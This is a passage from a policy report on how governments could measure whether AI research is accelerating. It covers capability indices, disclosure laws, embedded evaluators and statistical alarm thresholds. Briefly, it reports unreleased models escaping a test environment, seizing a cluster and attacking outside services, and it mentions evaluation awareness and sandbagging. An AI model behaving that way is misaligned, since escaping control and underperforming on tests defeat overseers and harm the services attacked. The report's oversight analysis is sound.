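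The index can also exaggerate the speed of change. A task counts towards the 26% once it moves from AL3 to AL4, however small the improvement. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest advance could have moved them all up. The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks.

The same report gives some of the compute data that Chan and colleagues ask for. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes this work as safety monitoring, which is much narrower than the safety work in Raj's account. A government would need a fixed definition of safety work before comparing two companies. Anthropic also cautions that safety research can take a lot of people's time but little compute.

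An older series is the share of merged code (code accepted into Anthropic's software) that Claude wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts this share above 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Each engineer also merged roughly eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines are easy to count, but AI may write more of them than a job needs, or write programs that nobody would have bothered with before. The share also has little room left to rise, so, like a saturated benchmark, it will soon be uninformative.

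OpenAI announced a milestone rather than an index. In *Research acceleration*, on 6 September, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI both chose the definition and judged when it had met it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

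OpenAI's spending figures are more useful for a baseline. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart of the median researcher's daily AI use in dollars. Use was close to zero in February, around $150 in June and about $600 by late August. At the August rate, a researcher would use about $150,000 of AI in 250 working days, which is comparable to a salary. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

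### Whether progress feeds on itself

Better AI may speed up AI research, but research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. In March 2025, the research group Forethought compared these two effects using a single number, *r*, which is how many times software performance doubles when research effort doubles. The speedup outweighs the growing difficulty if *r* is greater than one.

A standard model of innovation shows why one is the dividing line. Let *S* be the efficiency of the software and *R* the research effort. The growth rate of *S* is

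*R*ᵃ / *S*ᵇ

where *a* measures how much extra effort helps and *b* how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this model *r* is *a*/*b*. Now suppose AI does all the research, so that software twice as good amounts to twice the effort. *R* then rises in step with *S*, and the growth rate becomes *S*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. It increases as the software improves if *a* is larger than *b*, which is to say if *r* is above one.

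For example, suppose *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes four months. If *r* is 1.25, the next two doublings take about 3.4 and 2.8 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.75, they take about 4.8 and 5.7 months, and progress slows even though no human is delaying it.

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. Progress accelerates by itself, without any more people or chips, if

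*r* × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

They set *r* at about 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 when the ECI measures capability. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

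The paper estimates the actual productivity gain per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

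This result depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is disputed. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate above, while research effort still triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7% a point, so Anthropic's 9% would be enough. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% a point, which is below the threshold under either assumption about efficiency growth.

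So the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet. But this estimate is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The calculation also omits the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and strengthens the loop. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

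The record so far suggests that much of the extra output is wasted or held up. While Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code, the yearly gain in the top ECI score rose from about 12 points (between o1 and GPT-5) to about 15 (between GPT-5 and Astra). Some of the benefit may come later, since research done in the summer shows up only in later models. But a simpler obstacle is that people now have to review all that code and cannot keep up, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

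Engineers know this problem as Amdahl's law. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of ten. The total falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that step needed no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. AI could therefore cause a burst of progress that fades once the step it can't improve uses most of the compute.

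AI may also be making the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares this to a robot helping with the harvest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test of how agents perform on work that people have already improved many times. Over 82 rounds of improvement, volunteers had made a small language model train 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models a late version of the code and a budget of up to $10,000, and the models added little. People had needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1% improvement.

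Even with these measures, a government might not see an acceleration coming. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a "reproduction number", like the one used for epidemics, and shows that it can pass one before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast while the number is below one, if companies are simply adding chips and staff. Officials who watched only the slope of the ECI could therefore misjudge whether the number had passed one. They would do better to measure how much each new model speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial, which could compare the output of researchers given the new model with that of researchers given the old one. Only the companies could run such a trial on unreleased models.

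## Who collects the data and how it can be checked

Outsiders usually cannot test the models that matter most for a baseline, because AI companies often use a new model for months, including for AI research, before releasing it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data, shows how much outsiders can miss. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models, one of which had finished training in July.

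Released models alone leave more room for doubt about whether progress has accelerated. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that they are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Epoch can only score models it can use, which may partly explain why its benchmarking disagreed with Anthropic's in August.

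A constant delay between internal use and release would do little harm, because the public trend would still have the right slope and would only need to be shifted earlier by the length of the delay. But if the delay grew from three months to six over a year, outsiders would see nine months of progress in twelve months, and a government would record a 25% slowdown that never happened. The delay could grow because a company is holding a model back for safety reasons, or because it would rather use its best model for research than sell it.

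Late testing can also miss dangers. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

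### What companies disclose

The August 2026 IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) sorts the information governments need into five categories.

| Information | Examples | What companies disclose now |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities and the science of AI | Internal models' results on long tasks; how much compute, data and algorithms each contribute | Selected results, such as OpenAI's perplexity readings |
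| AI's skill at AI research | Tests of coding, designing experiments and setting priorities | Selected test results |
| Each company's automation of research | Division of compute; how often people review AI's work; the gap between internal and public models | Occasional figures, such as Anthropic's index and OpenAI's success rates |
| Risk management and incidents | Safety frameworks, the steps taken under them, accidents | Frameworks, which state law requires, but nothing specific to automated research |
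| Model behaviour specifications | Documents setting out the values and rules a company trains its model to follow | OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs by choice |

Companies used to publish more. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute and data, in 2022. IFP wants employees and industry bodies to press companies to publish such details again. IFP would make disclosure compulsory for risk management, incidents and behaviour specifications, but not for the items in the first three rows of the table.

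Those three rows contain nearly everything a baseline needs. If reporting stays voluntary, a company can stop publishing an index when the numbers become unflattering. It can also change a definition between releases, and no official could make it recalculate the old figures.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used internally. SB 53 also requires developers to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use to the state's emergency office, but not to the public. IFP points out that neither law requires anything specific to automated research, and that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack.

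California has since taken OpenAI to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but only after something has gone wrong.

Three federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report on any internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report security flaws, lawbreaking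 or dangers to the public.

None of these had become law by mid-November. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saw signs then that incident reporting and whistleblower protection might win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a member would have to reintroduce them.

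Of the three, the AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering the missing data, but it would produce only reports of incidents. A baseline also requires measurements from months when nothing alarming happened, to show how unusual the alarming months were.

### Public bodies

In the United States, CAISI, which tests AI models for the Department of Commerce, is the natural choice to collect the data. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184, and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has suggested between $50 million and $100 million. These sums are modest for the industry, where METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August. IFP thinks CAISI's independence matters more than its size. It wants CAISI to place its own staff inside the companies and to have a direct line to a senior White House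 or cabinet official. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Wiblin suggests attaching CAISI's funding to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattack, chemistry and biology, and checks how easily users can get around the models' safeguards. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 it was finding faster progress, so a government that had adopted the December figure would have had to replace it within six months.

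The European Union has the strongest legal power to demand data. Since August 2026, its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to provide documents and other information, and to seek fines if they don't comply. But the EU's rules apply to models that companies place on the European market, so it is unclear how much the office can demand about a model used only inside an American laboratory.

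All three bodies draw on a small pool of outside expertise. METR is a partner of the UK institute, gives technical help to the AI Office and belongs to a consortium set up by CAISI's parent agency. A mistake in METR's methods could therefore end up in several governments' baselines, and the agreement between those baselines would look like independent confirmation.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Negotiations over the terms were difficult. At an earlier stage, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

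Anthropic's arrangement with METR came fairly close to the promise. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs approval to publish.

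METR's access led it to assess at least one important measure differently from Anthropic. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

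Outsiders cannot retrace how METR reached its conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but Rodriguez notes that the company also removed most of the reasoning behind that figure. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal polls on the company's Slack messaging system, users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because people answer such questions badly.

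Evaluators with greater access seem to face heavier redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto over the whole text, and Anthropic removed nothing. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report. An evaluator who has read the training data and the test scores could reveal far more.

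OpenAI announced a narrower programme on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the field has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

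*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which Apollo can publish. Apollo cannot use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The subjects of these assessments limit their use for a baseline more than the terms do. Apollo is looking for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.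 None of the four has announced a study of how fast OpenAI's research is moving, so governments will have no estimate for OpenAI like the one METR made for Anthropic.

### Other ways to check a figure

Embedding people in a company is expensive. Outsiders can check some claims more cheaply by running tests themselves, as they have on early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4. But the results often arrive late. METR published the summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model.

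An earlier METR exercise would suit a baseline better. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models, the unedited reasoning those models write out before answering, and data on its recent pace of progress. METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals, whether or not anyone was releasing a model. A fixed schedule stops a company from choosing when it is assessed. However, the companies decided which of their private information METR could publish.

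Testers can keep their questions secret so that no company can train on them. A secret test loses some of its value each time a company's servers process the questions, so testers have to keep writing new ones. Secrecy protects only against scores that are too high, because a company that wants a low score can get one without seeing the questions in advance.

Auditors could check the records behind a figure. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a method based on auditing in other industries, in which a developer makes specific safety claims and an evaluator tries to verify or falsify each one. The same method could test a claim about pace, such as "AI leads 26% of our research". Compute records suit an audit particularly well because the uses have to add up to the total. If a company has 100 units of compute and records 10 units of automated research as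 customer service, its revenue per unit of customer service compute will look oddly low. The check is weaker where researchers and customers share servers.

Employees may know about a misleading figure long before an auditor finds it. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. An engineer who thinks the company has picked a self-serving definition of "research" might not qualify. Congress can also question people under oath without a new law or a presidential signature. Wiblin wants it to ask which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now, and with how much compute.

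### Gaming the numbers

Companies now mostly gain from high scores, which attract customers and investors. If a score could trigger regulation, they would gain from low ones. They could give testers an early version of a model, or limit the time and tools it gets during testing. They could also shift their effort to whatever the measure misses. If regulators set a limit on perplexity, for example, a company could work on its models' reasoning instead. If a rule were based on released models, it could release fewer.

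The reversal would also distort any comparison between the years before and after the rule. Suppose companies inflate their ECI scores by two points before a trigger exists and depress them by three points afterwards. Five points of progress would disappear from the record, equal to four months of progress at 15 points a year. Officials would see a slowdown right after their rule took effect and would credit the rule for it.

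Test results can mislead without anyone intending it. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, as one reason that testing a finished model is not enough. A tester who gets a low score may be unable to tell whether the model is weak, performed below its ability on its own, or was made to do so by the company.

Companies can also game written reports. Amodei has proposed a law requiring independently audited risk reports. Mowshowitz supports the idea but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one document to comply with SB 53 and another as its actual safety policy.

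Regulators could make it harder for companies to understate their progress by using several measures that are hard to lower all at once. A company can hold back on a test, but it would be reluctant to give its own researchers a worse model to keep their productivity down. Regulators could also let testers choose the model version and the tools, pick the test date at random and punish false statements. Each of these steps requires access that companies now grant voluntarily. Changing the tests often would make it harder to compare results over time, so a government would need to keep some measures fixed and accept that companies will learn to game them.

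### Trade secrets and dependence on the companies

Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is both a commercial and a safety argument. If a report meant to measure Anthropic's acceleration had explained how the company doubled its pace, rivals could have copied the method and sped up too.

IFP considers the risk of disclosing sensitive information manageable. Frontier companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the industry's general technical metrics, so publishing them would change little. IFP thinks the public interest in company-level figures on automated research outweighs their commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack, and accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the US government.

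Confidential reporting would let officials see the unredacted evidence, but other researchers could not check the officials' conclusions. It would also give hackers another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government agency holding figures from every frontier company would be a more attractive target than METR.

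The harder problem is that everyone who checks the companies depends on them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR takes no payment for risk assessments but accepts free access and tokens. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to an AI company should assess it.

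A public body such as CAISI would avoid the commercial ties, but it would still rely on companies to supply the models, explain the data and tell it what exists. IFP's proposal that CAISI contract with the same companies, for instance to subsidise compute for their safety teams, would tie it more closely to them. Legal powers like the EU's help, because a company cannot withdraw its cooperation after a bad report, but an official has to know that a model exists before demanding its test scores. Chip sales and data centres' electricity use could give a regulator some independent idea of how much computing a company does, though not of what its researchers have learned to do with it.

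## Telling a real change of pace from noise

The ECI record and METR's chart keep rising as new frontier models come out, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the pace has changed. To conclude that progress has departed from its baseline, an analyst needs a trend fitted to past scores and a measure of how far scores normally fall from it. The analyst also needs an alternative curve that would fit better if the pace had changed, and data that neither curve was fitted to. Without that data, the more flexible curve nearly always looks better because it can also fit random variation in the scores.

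### A trend and its scatter

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ECI scores of the 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering) that had set a record on the index since September 2024. The line rises 14 points a year. The record scores typically fall about 1.2 points from the line, and the furthest from it, GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, was 2.2 points below, so a model two points above the line is not unusual.

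The scores are themselves estimates, so Epoch combines both kinds of error into a 90% interval for the next record. When GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, the line was at 165.3 and the interval ran from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 166 or 167, well inside that range. Epoch had fitted the line to data from before Astra's release, so this was a fair test of the straight-line trend, though a small one.

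A later reading is harder to interpret. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, put the top score at 174 later in the autumn. By mid-November the trend line had reached 168 and the top of the interval 174, so this would be a borderline alarm. But the same chart gives GPT-4 a score of 122, down from 126 in Epoch's September data. Epoch seems to have re-estimated the scale in between, and some of the extra points may come from that. Refitting the old trend on the new scale would show whether they do.

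Measuring the pace itself takes longer than spotting a stray reading. If *n* records are spread evenly over *T* years, and each misses the line by a typical amount σ, the standard error of the slope is

(σ/*T*) × √(12(*n* − 1) / (*n*(*n* + 1)))

Epoch's records came 53 days apart on average. A pace estimated from four of them, which cover about five months, has a standard error of 3.7 points a year, so a true pace of 14 could easily be measured as 10 or 18. The standard error falls to 1.3 points with eight records, which cover a year, and to about half a point with fourteen, which cover almost two years.

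### Epoch's search for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most thorough public attempt to settle whether the pace has changed. It examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two that Epoch built itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code. It tried eight curves on each measure, where *y* is the score and *t* is time in years.

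| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Differs between reasoning models and the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break | Changes once, if the data justify a break |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
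| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ, with *p* above 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*ᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at time *t*₀ |

Epoch then tested how well each curve predicted later data. For the ECI, it fitted all eight curves to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far each one's predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves, and repeated the process to the end of the data. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months, though Epoch also checked the error for the next model alone and over three, nine and twelve months.

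A change in how often companies release models can look like a change in the pace of AI progress, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a value, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a line between records. Epoch also removed observations to see whether a different curve would fit best. It describes this check as approximate, not a formal statistical test.

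Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, regardless of how it prepared the data. The reasoning split, which fits reasoning models separately from the others, predicted best across those three. It shows reasoning models starting with a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. But on each measure alone, some of the other upward-bending curves did about as well, and Epoch says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal for planning, because the reasoning split implies that the pace rose once and has been steady since, while the hyperbolic curve implies that it is accelerating toward infinity.

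WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its data best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, a setting developers have not recently trained for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real break. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. Epoch warns that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

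The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Epoch knew in 2026 which models belonged on the second line, but an official watching in September 2024 would have had only one or two points to draw it through. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated the date of the break from the data, using 17 record-setting models up to December 2025. It found that the pace rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 in April 2024, with a 90% interval for the break from March 2023 to August 2024. That interval ends before the first reasoning models appeared, perhaps because the method required the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump had to show up as an earlier bend. This estimate also relied on hindsight, since it used data from the 20 months after April 2024.

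### Did the pace change again in 2026?

Epoch's September trend line is straight, so its index shows no further acceleration since reasoning models arrived. Anthropic had claimed an acceleration in April. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted one line to its models up to a chosen point and another to those after it. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on the point chosen. This is good evidence that progress sped up but poor evidence of how much, because the estimate more than doubles with the choice of point.

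Anthropic's index is an internal fork of Epoch's, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Few benchmarks link Anthropic's internal scores to the public ones, so nobody can compare the two indices' numbers directly. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the score that produced the bend more uncertain.

A larger difference is that Anthropic's line tracks one company, while Epoch's tracks whichever company is ahead. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Naam converted the scores to Epoch's scale and found that Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic but not for all companies. Epoch's table shows the same pattern for a related model, Claude Fable 5. When it came out in June, it scored almost five points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, but less than one point above the overall record, held by OpenAI's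 GPT-5.5 Pro.

Anthropic's scores on Epoch's index rose at about 11 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, then at about 23 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. Much of this doubling was catching up, since the record across all developers rose at about 17 points a year over the second period. Extending that period by one model, to Fable 5.1 in September, lowers Anthropic's rate from about 23 points a year to about 18, and the apparent speed-up from 2.1 times to 1.7.

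Anthropic's internal series has moved the other way, upward, as models were added. Mowshowitz notes that the company put its speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. Six weeks after the Opus 5.5 card, METR estimated 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this figure was higher because METR included newer, unreleased models. A real acceleration would produce rising estimates like these, but the three share most of their data, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

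METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it is. If the normal pace was 12.5 points a year, for example, but the pace in the comparison period was only 10, a new pace of 19 would be a speed-up of 1.5 times rather than 1.9. On balance, the evidence for an acceleration inside Anthropic looks fairly strong, but the evidence for one across the whole frontier is weak, partly because no outsider has measured the other companies' unreleased models in the same way.

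A single model can't show whether the pace of AI progress has changed. Todd pointed out in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat. In that case, progress would have jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Analysts also disagreed about the size of the jump in cyberattack skill, for which Mythos was best known. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of building working attacks, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?* put it on trend or a few weeks ahead, and level with GPT-5.5 on every comparable cyber test.

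### The choice of period

The estimated doubling time of METR's time horizons depends heavily on the start date an analyst chooses. In January 2026, METR re-estimated it at about 196 days using data since 2019, 131 days using data since 2023, and 89 days using data since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 12-hour horizon. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take 3.74 more doublings.

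| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Date of a 160-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | January 2027 |

The dates are 13 months apart, and all three come from the same organisation's measurements. Uncertainty about the starting point shifts the date by about as much. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. With the 131-day doubling time, starting from 5 hours would put the date in November 2027, and starting from 66 hours would put it in July 2026. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. That is sensible when the horizon is this noisy, but the slope depends on the period over which it is measured, and Fox adds that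 the faster trend since 2024 is less clear at an 80% success rate.

A long period gives a steadier estimate if the pace stayed constant, but it averages the old and new paces if the pace changed. Epoch's April study suggests that the pace did change, so the 196-day figure is a poor guide to next year. The 89-day figure covers the months when reasoning models arrived. If their arrival caused a one-off jump, a trend fitted to such a short period would overstate the pace that follows.

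The three doubling times implied horizons of about 25, 36 and 62 hours by September 2026. The next reading, a reported figure of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, was closest to the middle one. This is only a rough check, because METR had changed its tasks by then and the figure is third-hand. To avoid picking a convenient period afterwards, an official has to write the period down before the next reading arrives.

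### How long an alarm takes

Suppose the index normally rises 15 points a year and records scatter around that line by 2 points, rather than Epoch's 1.2, to allow for errors in the scores. Suppose officials know the baseline exactly and set an alarm for any record 4 points above it. Now suppose the pace doubles to 30 points a year.

The gap between the index and the baseline now grows by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, so it reaches the 4 points that trigger the alarm after 3.2 months. By then the index has gained 8 points, which would normally take 6.4 months, and officials already face the models they had expected about three months later.

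A lower threshold would give governments earlier warnings but also more false alarms. The last column of the table assumes seven records a year, with independent, normally distributed errors.

| Alarm threshold | Time to reach it | Normal progress passed by then | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.6 months | 3.2 months | 70% |
| 4 points | 3.2 months | 6.4 months | 15% |
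| 6 points | 4.8 months | 9.6 months | 1% |

A government that got a false alarm in most years would soon ignore the alarms, or would hold back useful technology without good reason. But a threshold that almost never gives a false alarm lets nearly ten months of normal progress pass before it fires. Only better measurement can reduce both false alarms and delay. If the scatter fell from 2 points to 1, a 2-point alarm would be as reliable as the 4-point alarm is now, and it would fire in half the time.

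These delays assume a new reading every day, but in practice officials have to wait for a model good enough to set a record. With gaps between records like those in Epoch's data, the wait after the index passes the threshold averages about a month. The alarm then fires after 4.3 months, when AI has made 8.5 months' worth of normal progress. The longest gap between records was 104 days. If a gap that long began just before the index passed the threshold, the alarm would fire after about 6.6 months, when AI had made more than a year's worth of normal progress. Faster progress might shorten the wait by bringing records closer together, but testing unreleased models on a fixed schedule would shorten it more reliably.

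Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the pace rises by a quarter, from 15 points a year to 18.75, the 4-point alarm takes almost 13 months to go off. Detection also takes longer with Epoch's real interval than in this example, because officials do not know the baseline exactly and its projection gets less certain every month. The top of the interval was 5.5 points above the projected baseline in early September 2026 and will be 6.4 points above it by January. If the pace had doubled in September, the record would have taken nearly six months to rise above the interval.

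Access to a company's internal data does not remove the delay. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

This kind of alarm also doesn't distinguish a faster pace from a one-time jump, because a single model 5 points above the line sets it off in both cases. To tell them apart, officials need the slope of the records that follow, and after four more records the standard error on that slope is still several points a year.

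### Finding the cause

Even a well-established change of pace may have several causes. Epoch attributes the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models but says the label is imprecise. Within the same few months, developers gave models more compute for answering, relied more on reinforcement learning and had them write out their reasoning. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, whose format developers had not trained for. This is some evidence that the training mattered, but it is weak because the benchmark has so little early data.

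Explanations for Anthropic's acceleration changed within a year. In April the company said it could confidently credit the gains it had identified in Mythos Preview to human research, because it had interviewed the people responsible. It admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. By November METR thought AI's help probably explained most of the acceleration, though other causes had likely played a large part in late 2025. METR was also confident that training compute had not been growing faster, which counts against Todd's suggestion in May. Both explanations may be correct for the months they cover. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the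 research.

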